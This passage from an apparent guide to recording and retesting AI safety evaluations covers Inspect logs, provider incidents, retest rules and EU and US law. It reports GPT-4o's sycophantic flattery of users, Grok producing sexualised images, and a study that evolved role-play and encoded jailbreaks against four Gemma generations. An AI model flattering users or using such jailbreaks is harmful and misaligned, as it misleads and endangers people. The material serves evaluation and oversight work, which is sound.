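Hashing the system prompt shows whether two runs used exactly the same text. Nobody can turn the hash back into the text, so the contractor also has to keep a copy of each version. If the application inserts the date or the client's name into the prompt, every request gets a new hash. Hashing the template before the application fills it in avoids this.

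### What Inspect records by itself

Teams that use Inspect get much of the test record automatically. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists what goes into each log, including the requested model, the models assigned to roles such as grader, the scorers with their options, and the versions of software packages. The log also identifies the commit, a saved state of the test's code in the version-control program Git. A field called `dirty` shows whether the code had uncommitted changes.

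Inspect stores the options of a test twice, once with the defaults filled in and once with only the values the user chose, so a later reader can see which values were deliberate. If someone changes a setting during the run with Inspect's control command, the log records the new value, the time and the person's name. The command `inspect log export-config` turns a log into a file that can start the same run again.

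A Hugging Face log from 16 December 2025 shows how much information can still be missing. It records a run of two of the 4,321 questions in SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It looks like a trial run, so the gaps are excusable, but a serious test with the same settings would have them too.

The log includes a commit, but `dirty` is true, so the commit alone isn't enough to recover the code. The package list contains only a development version of Inspect. The sampling settings are empty, so the run used the provider's defaults at the time, which the log doesn't include. The requests went to Hugging Face's router, which passes them to other hosts, and the log has no record of which host was used. The responses came back under the name "llama3.1-8b", without the "Instruct". That may just be the host's label for the same model, but the log isn't enough to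 confirm it.

The scorer's options are also empty, and no model has the grader role. To find out that Llama graded its own answers, a reader has to check the saved grading messages and the token counts, which list only one model.

Inspect can record only what it sends and receives, so its logs don't show the provider's weights, hardware or filter versions. When the contractor tests through the practice's website, they don't include the calls to Google or Cloudflare either. The application has to log those calls, and the contractor can match the two logs by sending a unique ID with each test prompt.

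Inspect doesn't keep all the raw traffic by default either. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it saves the complete request and response for errors and for the first few calls to each model, and the option `--log-model-api` saves them for every call. Inspect always keeps the provider's IDs, which a customer can quote when asking about a particular request. However, the documentation lists request IDs for OpenAI, Anthropic, Groq, Mistral and Bedrock, but not for Google.

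Raw requests are worth keeping because the settings in a log may differ from those the provider received. UK AISI's *Model Providers* explains that Inspect no longer passes a temperature to Anthropic, whose API rejects it as of the version dated 21 October 2026. Inspect logs a warning and continues the run. The log could therefore list a chosen temperature of 0 when Claude used its own temperature setting.

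Inspect also has defaults that can make a test differ from the product. It sets Google's filter thresholds unless the user chooses them, so a team whose application leaves them unset may be testing a different configuration from the one it uses. For OpenAI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, Inspect takes the region from an environment variable unless the user specifies one. The log has no separate field for the region, but it includes a region given with `-M aws_region` among the model options.

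Whoever writes a log controls every field in it, which is a problem for an auditor who receives the log from someone else. Inspect's editing function keeps a history of score corrections, including who made each one and why, but a person could also alter the file directly. Sending the auditor a hash of the finished log on the day of the test lets them detect later changes. Opening a log is safe, but retrying or rescoring it can run code specified in the log.

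### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists what a software product contains. The two main standard formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, have added sections for AI. The AI profile in SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has fields for the type of model, its training, its known limitations, its performance measures and an assessment of its safety risk. A companion profile describes datasets. CycloneDX 1.5, released in 2023, added a model card that covers the model's architecture, training data, inputs, outputs and test results.

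These lists work best for files that a company can keep its own copy of. A team that runs Llama Guard on its own machines can list the hash of the weights, and anyone with the list can check whether their copy matches. For Gemini, the practice could list only a name, a supplier and an address. It could list the published hash of Llama Guard, but that wouldn't show which copy Cloudflare is running.

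Both formats describe a product, not an individual request. The hyperparameters in SPDX's AI profile are those used to build the model, so the temperature used for a particular answer doesn't belong there. Neither format has dedicated fields for recording which model returned an answer, whether a filter was down or whether a fallback took over. A company could put these details in the formats' free-form extensions, but another company might name them differently. It makes more sense to keep the component list as one document and put its hash in each test record.

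### GPT-4o in April 2025

Past incidents show which of these fields would have been useful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers users had given a thumbs-up.

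Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It went ahead without announcing the update, and by Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. The name "GPT-4o" stayed the same throughout, although it could mean several things:

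| Date | What a ChatGPT user could get as "GPT-4o" |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Old version |
| 24–25 April | Old or new version, during the rollout |
| 26–27 April | New version |
| Late on 27 April | New version with a changed system prompt |
| 28–29 April | New or old version, during the rollback |
| After the rollback | Old version |

A researcher who had recorded the exact time of each answer could use OpenAI's later account to tell which version produced the answers from 26 April and most of 27 April. The time isn't enough for the days of the rollout and rollback, because two users could have had different versions at the same moment. Separating those answers would have required a label on each one identifying both the weights and the system prompt.

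Saved answers would have helped even more than version labels. Nobody can run a new test on a version that OpenAI has withdrawn, but a researcher who saved its answers can still grade them for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain their known limitations.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

Three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's technical report. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted answers from three models. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for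 almost two weeks.

Users noticed the trouble with Sonnet 4 before Anthropic did. According to the company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), it began on 5 August, but Anthropic didn't open an incident until early September. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the faults. It runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms varied with the hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

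Testers who had recorded the exact date of each test could have checked later whether their results might have been affected. On 9 September, the incident log listed problems with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, along with reports about Opus 4.1 that Anthropic was still investigating. The technical report, published on 17 September, gave 25 to 28 August as the affected dates for Opus 4.1. Someone who had tested that model on 26 August would have found nothing definite in the log on 9 September, but the technical report would have given them good reason to repeat the test. If they had recorded only "August 2025", they could not have told from their records whether the test fell within the affected dates.

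Even the exact time of a request gives only the probability that it was misrouted. If a tester had sent 400 prompts to Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, and requests were misrouted at random, about 64 would have been affected. To identify them, the tester would have needed to know which servers handled them. Customers couldn't see that, but with the request IDs they could at least have asked Anthropic. If each response had been labeled with the type of hardware that produced it, users could also have sorted their complaints by hardware, which might have made the pattern clearer sooner.

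### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The next spring, three changes made Claude Code seem worse without altering the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives their dates.

| Change | In force, 2026 | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The effort value in each request |
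| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Complete requests from late in a session |
| A system prompt instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A hash of the system prompt |

Anthropic announced the first change to users in a message inside the product, but someone reading a colleague's test results wouldn't have seen it and might not have known about the change. Anthropic's own checks didn't catch the other two changes. The company started investigating user complaints in early March, but at first neither staff use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

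The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. From then on, each request included an instruction to the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning, so a complete log would have shown it. Inspect's default log, which keeps only the first few calls, would have ended long before the bug appeared. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments had hidden the bug from its staff. It has promised that more of its staff will use the public build.

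Anthropic added the instruction to write less on 16 April, together with a new model, Opus 4.7. A company that tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 on 15 April and with Opus 4.7 on 17 April would have changed both the model and the system prompt. If scores fell, the company would probably have blamed the new model. When Anthropic later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models. If the company had recorded a hash of the system prompt with each result, it could have seen that the model wasn't the only thing that had changed.

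The API was unaffected throughout, so a record also has to include the product name. "Opus 4.6, March 2026" could refer to an affected session in Claude Code or an unaffected one through the API.

### Grok from December 2025

The companies eventually published dates and causes for the first three incidents. xAI has disclosed much less about the sexualised images that Grok produced from late December 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

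Vergnolle argues that Grok's guardrails were either removed or never built, so it isn't clear that anything changed. If xAI removed them, a log of configuration changes would show when, and which earlier tests no longer applied. If xAI never built them, the log would have no such entry, and the useful record would be the test results from before the launch.

It is also hard to date the repair. Reuters' *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (2026) quotes a 2 January post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" and urgent fixes, but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its engineers have done. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) mentions a first restriction on images about a week after that post. On 14 January X, the social network that carries Grok, announced measures to stop the Grok account from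 editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The German broadcaster DW reports that X also began blocking some image generation based on location.

The next day, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still make such edits. The restriction might not have reached every user yet, or it might have missed some ways of wording a request. Some of the reports might have concerned another version of Grok, since Vergnolle counts three variants and X's statement referred to "the Grok account". A notice listing a version number, a start time, and the affected products and regions would have let outsiders test the claim.

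In June, the French technology site Clubic reported on an investigation by the magazine *Wired*. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician that were still available on Grok.com. This shows that the site was hosting the images, but not whether Grok had made them before or after the January restrictions. A creation time and version label on each image would settle that.

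Almost a year after the first reports, the European Commission's investigation is still open. X has published three annual reports on the risks of its service, none of which assessed Grok. No record format would have prevented that omission, because someone first has to decide to include the system.

### How often outsiders can repeat published results

*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (Angermeir et al., 2025) looked at 86 articles from two 2024 conferences. Of the 18 that used OpenAI's models and had published their materials, only five were fit to repeat. None of the five was fully reproducible, though two seemed partly reproducible. These were studies of programming, not safety, and changes to the models are only one possible reason for the failures. The articles that used OpenAI's models but hadn't shared their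 materials would probably have been no easier to reproduce.

Benchmarks and human evaluations have similar gaps. *BetterBench* (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most didn't make their results easy to replicate. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz and colleagues (2023) looked for language-processing studies with human judges that other laboratories could repeat. Only 13% of the papers had low enough barriers to repeating them and enough obtainable information, even after the researchers had written to the authors. All of these studies predate the newest models and tools. Nobody seems to have counted how many safety evaluations report their system prompt, filter settings and grader version.

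### Privacy, storage and secrecy

Keeping everything would make the best record, but a client's question may contain details of their health or debts. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, while legal logging duties can set a minimum period. The practice deletes the text after 30 days and keeps the settings, so nobody can regrade an answer after that. Replacing the question with a hash gives weak protection, because someone who guesses the wording can confirm it by computing the hash.

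The contractor's own test prompts contain nothing about clients, so the practice can keep the answers to them indefinitely. The weekly check of 250 prompts then provides a long-term sample of how the assistant behaved. The practice still needs to limit access to this sample, since answers to harmful prompts may be harmful.

A test can also leave copies of its messages with the provider. For OpenAI's Responses API, Inspect has a setting that controls whether OpenAI stores them. UK AISI's guide lists the setting as on by default in one place, but states in another that Inspect doesn't store messages by default, so a team that cares about storage should set it explicitly.

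Storage is cheap for a small service. If the practice answers 300 questions a day and each record takes 2 kilobytes, a year's records come to about 220 megabytes. A service with 100 million requests a day would need about 73 terabytes a year for the same fields. Complete agent logs grow much faster, because each request repeats the conversation so far. If an agent takes 100 turns and each adds one page, the conversation is 100 pages long, but the requests add up to 5,050 pages. Inspect now stores repeated messages once and compresses the files better, which UK AISI says has made typical agent logs about ten times smaller.

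Secrecy is harder for a customer to get around. Providers have legitimate reasons not to publish their system prompts or the workings of their filters, but they could still return a meaningless label for each layer, such as one for the weights and one for the filters, that changes only when that layer does. OpenAI's fingerprint combined too much in a single string to serve this purpose. An attacker could still use such a label to learn when a filter had changed and was worth probing again, so a provider might prefer to keep the labels private and give them to auditors on request. Until providers offer something like this, a customer with a doubtful result can only ask the provider about it, giving the request ID. The ID is useful only while the provider keeps its log, so it's best to ask soon.

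## Retesting after a change and wording claims for regulators

Suppose the contractor asks Cloudflare about a doubtful result and learns that Cloudflare has replaced the guard model. The practice can't afford to repeat its whole safety test after every change like this. The contractor needs a rule for how much of the test to repeat, and the practice needs to know what it can claim about the assistant until the retesting is done.

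### How much to repeat

How much to retest depends on which part changed and on what the practice claims. A claim about the present, such as "our assistant stops about 92% of harmful prompts", needs a retest whenever a change could affect the answers, but a dated result, such as "370 of 400 harmful prompts refused or blocked on 2 December", does not.

A short fixed test set is usually enough after changes that should not affect the safeguards. The practice already has one in its weekly check of 250 prompts, plus the three that the guard model should block. Changes to the parts that control refusals need a full evaluation.

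| What changed | Least the contractor should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the message after a block | No retest | It doesn't affect what gets through |
| Grader | Rescore the saved answers | The assistant hasn't changed |
| Serving software, chips or region | Short set | Rounding changes few verdicts, but the region can decide whether a filter runs |
| System prompt, in parts unrelated to safety | Short set | Small edits can still shift refusals |
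| Filter threshold or guard model | Run the new filter on saved prompts and answers, then fully test every category the claim covers | The filter decides what gets through |
| Safety instructions, reasoning setting or precision | Full evaluation | Each has moved unsafe answers by several percentage points in experiments |
| Weights or host | Full evaluation with new attacks | Old attacks may no longer work while new ones do |
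| Languages, users, tools or types of input | Full evaluation with new prompts | The old prompts don't cover the new use |

The contractor should move up a level if the claim concerns severe harm, or if the short set shows more than the usual variation. Passing the short set isn't enough to renew a precise claim, because the weekly check would miss a 4-point rise in unsafe answers nearly half the time. The practice could say that a 250-prompt check found no clear change, but it couldn't put a new date on the 92% figure.

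A change can also affect a system that nobody touched. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses the ratings to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the ratings more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system's makers validated it on the old ratings, so its alarms may get worse. The contractor should therefore check which other parts use the changed part's output.

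### Four generations of Gemma

New weights need a full evaluation even if the new model is better in other ways. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) attacked four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. The attacking software started with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and disguised them, for example as role-play or in a simple code. It kept the most successful attack for each combination of strategy, code and type of harm, then varied those attacks over 200 rounds. An attack counted as successful if a small Llama model judged the answer harmful and not a refusal.

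| Model | Parameters | Evolved attacks that succeeded | Original 400 requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 21.3% ± 3.7 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 19.0% ± 10.6 | 5.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 33.7% ± 1.3 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 12.3% ± 4.2 | 4.6% |

The ± figures are standard deviations across three runs with different random seeds. Gemma 3's lowest run (32.9%) was above Gemma 2's highest (30.6%). But there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and in two of them every result in one group is higher than every result in the other. The p-value can't be lower than 0.10, so Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

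The original requests provide some further evidence, since about 21 of the 400 succeeded against Gemma 2 and about 45 against Gemma 3. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap that large would appear only about once in 500 tests. But this calculation ignores the grader's mistakes, and a larger Llama model agreed with only 34 of the 46 "harmful" labels that Mitra checked.

The 400 fixed requests clearly show the rise in Gemma 3, although Mitra argues that fixed benchmarks would have missed it. A test that only reused old jailbreaks would have missed it, because attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A team that replayed its Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 would have seen the success rate fall from 19.0% to around 5%, and might have concluded that the new model was safer. The contractor should therefore keep the fixed prompts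 for comparison and also generate new attacks against each new model.

An overall improvement can hide a decline in one category. Attacks involving misinformation succeeded 16.7% of the time against Gemma 2 and 52.8% against Gemma 4, although the Gemma 4 figure varied widely between runs. The study can't show why Gemma 3 did worse, because the models differ in size and training, and Gemma 3 was the first to accept images.

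Attack success rates also depend on how success is defined. The first version of the study, from June, counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which gave rates of 34% to 69%. The November revision counts only harmful answers. The four models ranked in the same order in both versions, but a company that quoted "attack success" without defining it could have been off by a factor of two or three.

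### What the law requires

Some companies may also have a legal duty to reassess a system after a change. Whether they do depends on the law, and several points are unsettled.

The European Union's AI Act uses "provider" for the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. We call this company the "legal provider" because "provider" has a different meaning elsewhere in this report. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The veterinary practice is probably both, but its assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

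| Law or code | Can a new filter, default or routing rule count if the weights stay the same? | Who answers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, if it was unplanned and affects compliance or the system's purpose | The legal provider, or someone else who makes the modification | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Safeguards help decide whether a system is lawful; the effect of weakening them later is unsettled | The legal provider; a deployer for its own abuse | 2 December 2026 |
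| EU code for general-purpose AI | Yes, if it undermines the case that the risk is acceptable | The developer that signed the code | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Unsettled; depends partly on the developer's own criteria | The developer | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Untested | The developer | 1 January 2027 |
| Consumer-protection law | The question is whether the change makes a claim misleading | Whoever makes the claim | Already in force |

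### High-risk systems in the EU

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also covers companies outside the EU that put AI systems on the market there.

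The postponement didn't change the articles on logging and accuracy. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, including events that could help identify a substantial modification. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate and robust throughout their life, and the legal provider must declare their accuracy in the instructions. If a new filter makes a system less accurate, the declared figure may be wrong even though the weights haven't changed. It's unsettled whether the declaration must include a refusal rate.

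Legal providers must also have a plan for monitoring a system after it goes on the market. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans.

A "substantial modification" triggers a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines it as a change not foreseen in the initial assessment that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention weights. If the vendor of a recruitment tool switches off a filter that removes details like a candidate's age before the model ranks applications, the rankings may become discriminatory. That would probably count as a substantial modification, while adding a filter for swear words probably wouldn't.

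CERRE recommends that official guidance cover changes to safeguards, including reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and new safety thresholds. It treats some harder cases as open questions. For example, a personnel department might use a setting the vendor provides to lower the score applicants need to be shortlisted, or a vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer version. As of June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still working on its guidelines. A routing rule that sends some applications to another model raises much the same question as replacing the model.

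A company can avoid some reassessments by planning changes in advance. Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the legal provider has determined them in advance and assessed them. The definition in Article 3(23) also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, whether or not the system keeps learning. A vendor could therefore write in its plan, "We may replace the guard model if the new one misses no more than 2% of prohibited answers in our 2,000-answer test and wrongly blocks no more than 3% of permitted ones," and run that test before each replacement. An assessor couldn't evaluate a plan that only included "we may update our filters", because it has no test or error limits.

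CERRE points out that, under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, even after a substantial modification companies needn't repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect. That fits the retest rule above, provided the company can show which aspects are unaffected.

### Who answers for a change

A company that makes a substantial modification to another company's high-risk system becomes the legal provider of the modified system. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

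A host's position is less clear. If a cloud company changes the default filter underneath the recruitment tool, the vendor still has to make sure its tool complies. The Act requires the vendor and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the vendor needs, and they can be fined if they don't. But according to CERRE, the Act largely doesn't cover how companies should tell each other about modifications. The vendor should therefore make sure the contract requires suppliers to notify it of changes.

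It's unsettled whether the cloud company would become the legal provider by changing the filter. The company might have made a substantial modification without knowing that its filter was part of a recruitment tool. A deployer faces a similar question when it changes a setting the vendor made available, such as the shortlist score.

### A ban that depends partly on filters

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists this as the ninth prohibited practice. The ban covers systems meant to produce such material. It also covers a system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical modification and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse.

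The European Union lists refusal training, safe prompt design, guardrails and content filters among possible safeguards. Two systems with identical weights could therefore differ in legal status because only one has a working filter.

It is less clear whether the ban applies if a company removes the filter later. For providers, the ban covers placing a system on the market or putting it into service, and the Act defines both by the first supply or use, so a company might argue that its system was lawful at that point. But the requirement to correct reported misuse suggests that the safeguards have to keep working, and a regulator would probably reject a reading that let companies switch them off the next day. The courts haven't settled this, though after incidents like Grok's it may be one of the first questions they face.

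A deployer breaks this ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A business that uses a poorly protected image generator for ordinary advertising doesn't break it, even if the legal provider should have installed better filters.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. A developer that signs its safety chapter writes a report on each model explaining why the model's large-scale risks are acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation, such as new training, new tools, a serious incident or evidence that the earlier tests were unreliable. If the developer plans the change, it must update the report before release.

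The code therefore doesn't depend on whether the weights changed. If a report relies on a classifier to block requests about biological weapons, removing the classifier undermines the report. Replacing it with a similar one may not, but the developer needs evidence that the two perform similarly.

The code also requires developers to assign internal responsibility for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. When a filter changes, the developer should be able to name the person who owns the risk and someone else who checks that person's decision.

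### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law's text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

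SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. One company could count the removal of a filter, while another could count only retraining. Anyone relying on these reports should read the developer's criteria first.

A large developer must also comply with its own framework. If it wants to remove a filter against biological weapons that the framework requires, it would need to change the framework. If that change is material, the developer must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The removal could therefore become public even if the developer doesn't consider the model substantially modified.

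SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains. It's unsettled whether a developer makes a misleading statement by leaving an old web page online after removing the filter it describes.

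These rules leave out most everyday safety claims. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The practice's refusal rate is well outside that definition. SB 53's duties also fall on the developer that trained the model, so they don't apply to a host that changes the filters on someone else's model.

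New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like California's law, covers safety disclosures by large developers and false or misleading statements about safety. Nobody has yet tested how it applies to a changed filter. Companies should work from the amended text, because many summaries describe the stricter version that legislators passed in June 2025.

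### Deceptive claims

Consumer-protection law applies to the practice as well as to the large developers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The EU's rules on unfair commercial practices also prohibit claims and omissions that mislead consumers.

In April 2025, the FTC accused Workado of overstating how well its software could detect AI-written text. Workado advertised an accuracy of 98%, but independent testing found 53% on general text. According to the FTC, the developers had trained the underlying model mainly on academic writing. A company can also end up making a claim that goes beyond its evidence if its filter changes and it keeps advertising the old figure.

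The practice is responsible for what it tells its clients, even if a false statement came from Google or Cloudflare. It may be able to rely on a supplier's test, but only if the test covered the settings the practice uses. Even a true claim that gives the test date can mislead. If the practice quotes a figure from its December test in June and leaves out that it knows the guard model has changed, clients may reasonably assume that the figure still applies.

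### Rewriting a vague claim

"Our assistant blocks harmful requests" is false if one harmful request gets through, and gives readers no way to tell how often that happens. The practice's records from 2 December contain enough information for a better claim. Suppose someone has also read 100 of the answers and disagreed with the grader about four:

> On 2 December 2026, our website's assistant refused or blocked 370 of 400 harmful English-language prompts (92.5%; 95% confidence interval 89.5% to 94.7%). It used gemini-3.8-flash through the Gemini API and Cloudflare, with our system prompt of 2 November, a temperature of 0.7, and none of Google's adjustable filters. Cloudflare Guardrails, which Cloudflare says uses Llama Guard 3 8B, blocked self-harm content and flagged specialised advice. GPT-6 Luna graded the answers using version 3 of our instructions. A person checked 100 of its verdicts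 and disagreed with four. We will withdraw this result on 2 March 2027, or earlier if the model, system prompt, filters or host changes, or if a weekly check shows more than the usual variation.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from using 400 prompts instead of many more of the same kind. It doesn't cover the grader's mistakes or prompts of another kind, such as new jailbreaks or questions in Spanish. The practice should make the prompt set available to an auditor, who otherwise couldn't tell what "harmful" means in the claim.

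The expiry date covers changes that nobody detects. Without it, a claim would last indefinitely if the provider never announced a change. Three months is a matter of judgement, and a team using an alias that moves every few weeks should choose a shorter period. Together, the date and the other conditions limit how long the practice might rely on an unbound claim.

The full version suits a regulator or a business customer. For clients, the practice could write "In a December 2026 test, our assistant refused or blocked 370 of 400 harmful prompts" and link to the details. It should remove both versions when the result expires.

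If a condition is triggered, the practice can report the change before completing a full evaluation. It could write something less reassuring than 92.5% but accurate: "Cloudflare replaced the guard model on 10 January. Our December result doesn't cover the new one, and we are retesting."

### Freezing a version or updating it

Updating a model can fix its flaws, but each update makes earlier test results less useful. Based on the Gemma study, a team that upgraded from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would probably have made its system easier to attack. If it then stayed on Gemma 3, it would have missed the improvement in Gemma 4.

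Under Article 111(2) of the EU AI Act, the Act's rules won't apply to most high-risk systems already on the market before the rules take effect unless their design changes significantly. The Act's bans still apply, and systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company might therefore put off a safety improvement to keep the exemption. It's unsettled whether adding a filter would be a significant design change, and guidance on "substantial modification" may not answer the question because the wording is different.

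CERRE warns that a broad definition of substantial modification could discourage companies from improving their systems. The members that supported its series of papers include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow definition, although CERRE's author takes sole responsibility for the views. The concern is still reasonable, because companies would repair fewer filters if each repair required a new conformity assessment.

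But a narrow definition can miss small changes that add up. Ten updates could each raise the rate of unsafe answers by half a percentage point, or two answers in a 400-prompt test. None would stand out from the usual variation, but together they would raise the rate by 5 points. CERRE suggests that regulators could require periodic reassessments to catch this, though it acknowledges the extra cost. A company can do much the same on its own by comparing each new version with both the originally approved version and the previous one.

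Whether to install an update before testing it fully depends on the risks of each choice. Suppose a known flaw causes 20 harmful answers a week and a full evaluation takes two weeks. Waiting would allow 40 harmful answers. The update fixes the flaw but might introduce a worse one that causes 100 harmful answers a week, or 200 by the end of the evaluation. Installing the update immediately leads to fewer harmful answers on average if the chance of the worse flaw is below 20%. If a short test on the first day would catch half of such flaws and let the company return to the old version, that threshold rises to about 33%. These numbers are usually guesses, but writing them down shows what the decision depends on.

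Providers could make the choice easier by giving safeguards version numbers. If Cloudflare let customers stay on a named version of its guard model, the contractor could test the next one before switching. Old versions would need an end date, because otherwise some customers would keep a flawed one for years.

With advance notice, customers know when to test, but the notice helps much less if the provider withdraws the old version on the day it releases the new one. If both versions are available for an overlap period, the contractor can run the paired test on the same prompts and see what the update changed. Thirty days would probably be enough for a veterinary practice, while a medical-device company might need several months. Keeping two versions running costs money, but much less for a guard model with 8 billion parameters than for a large model.

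An urgent repair can't wait for a notice period, and announcing a flaw in advance could help attackers, so the provider should install the repair for everyone immediately and announce it afterwards. The provider could keep the old version available to approved testers for a month, cut off from real users, so that customers could still measure what else the repair had changed.
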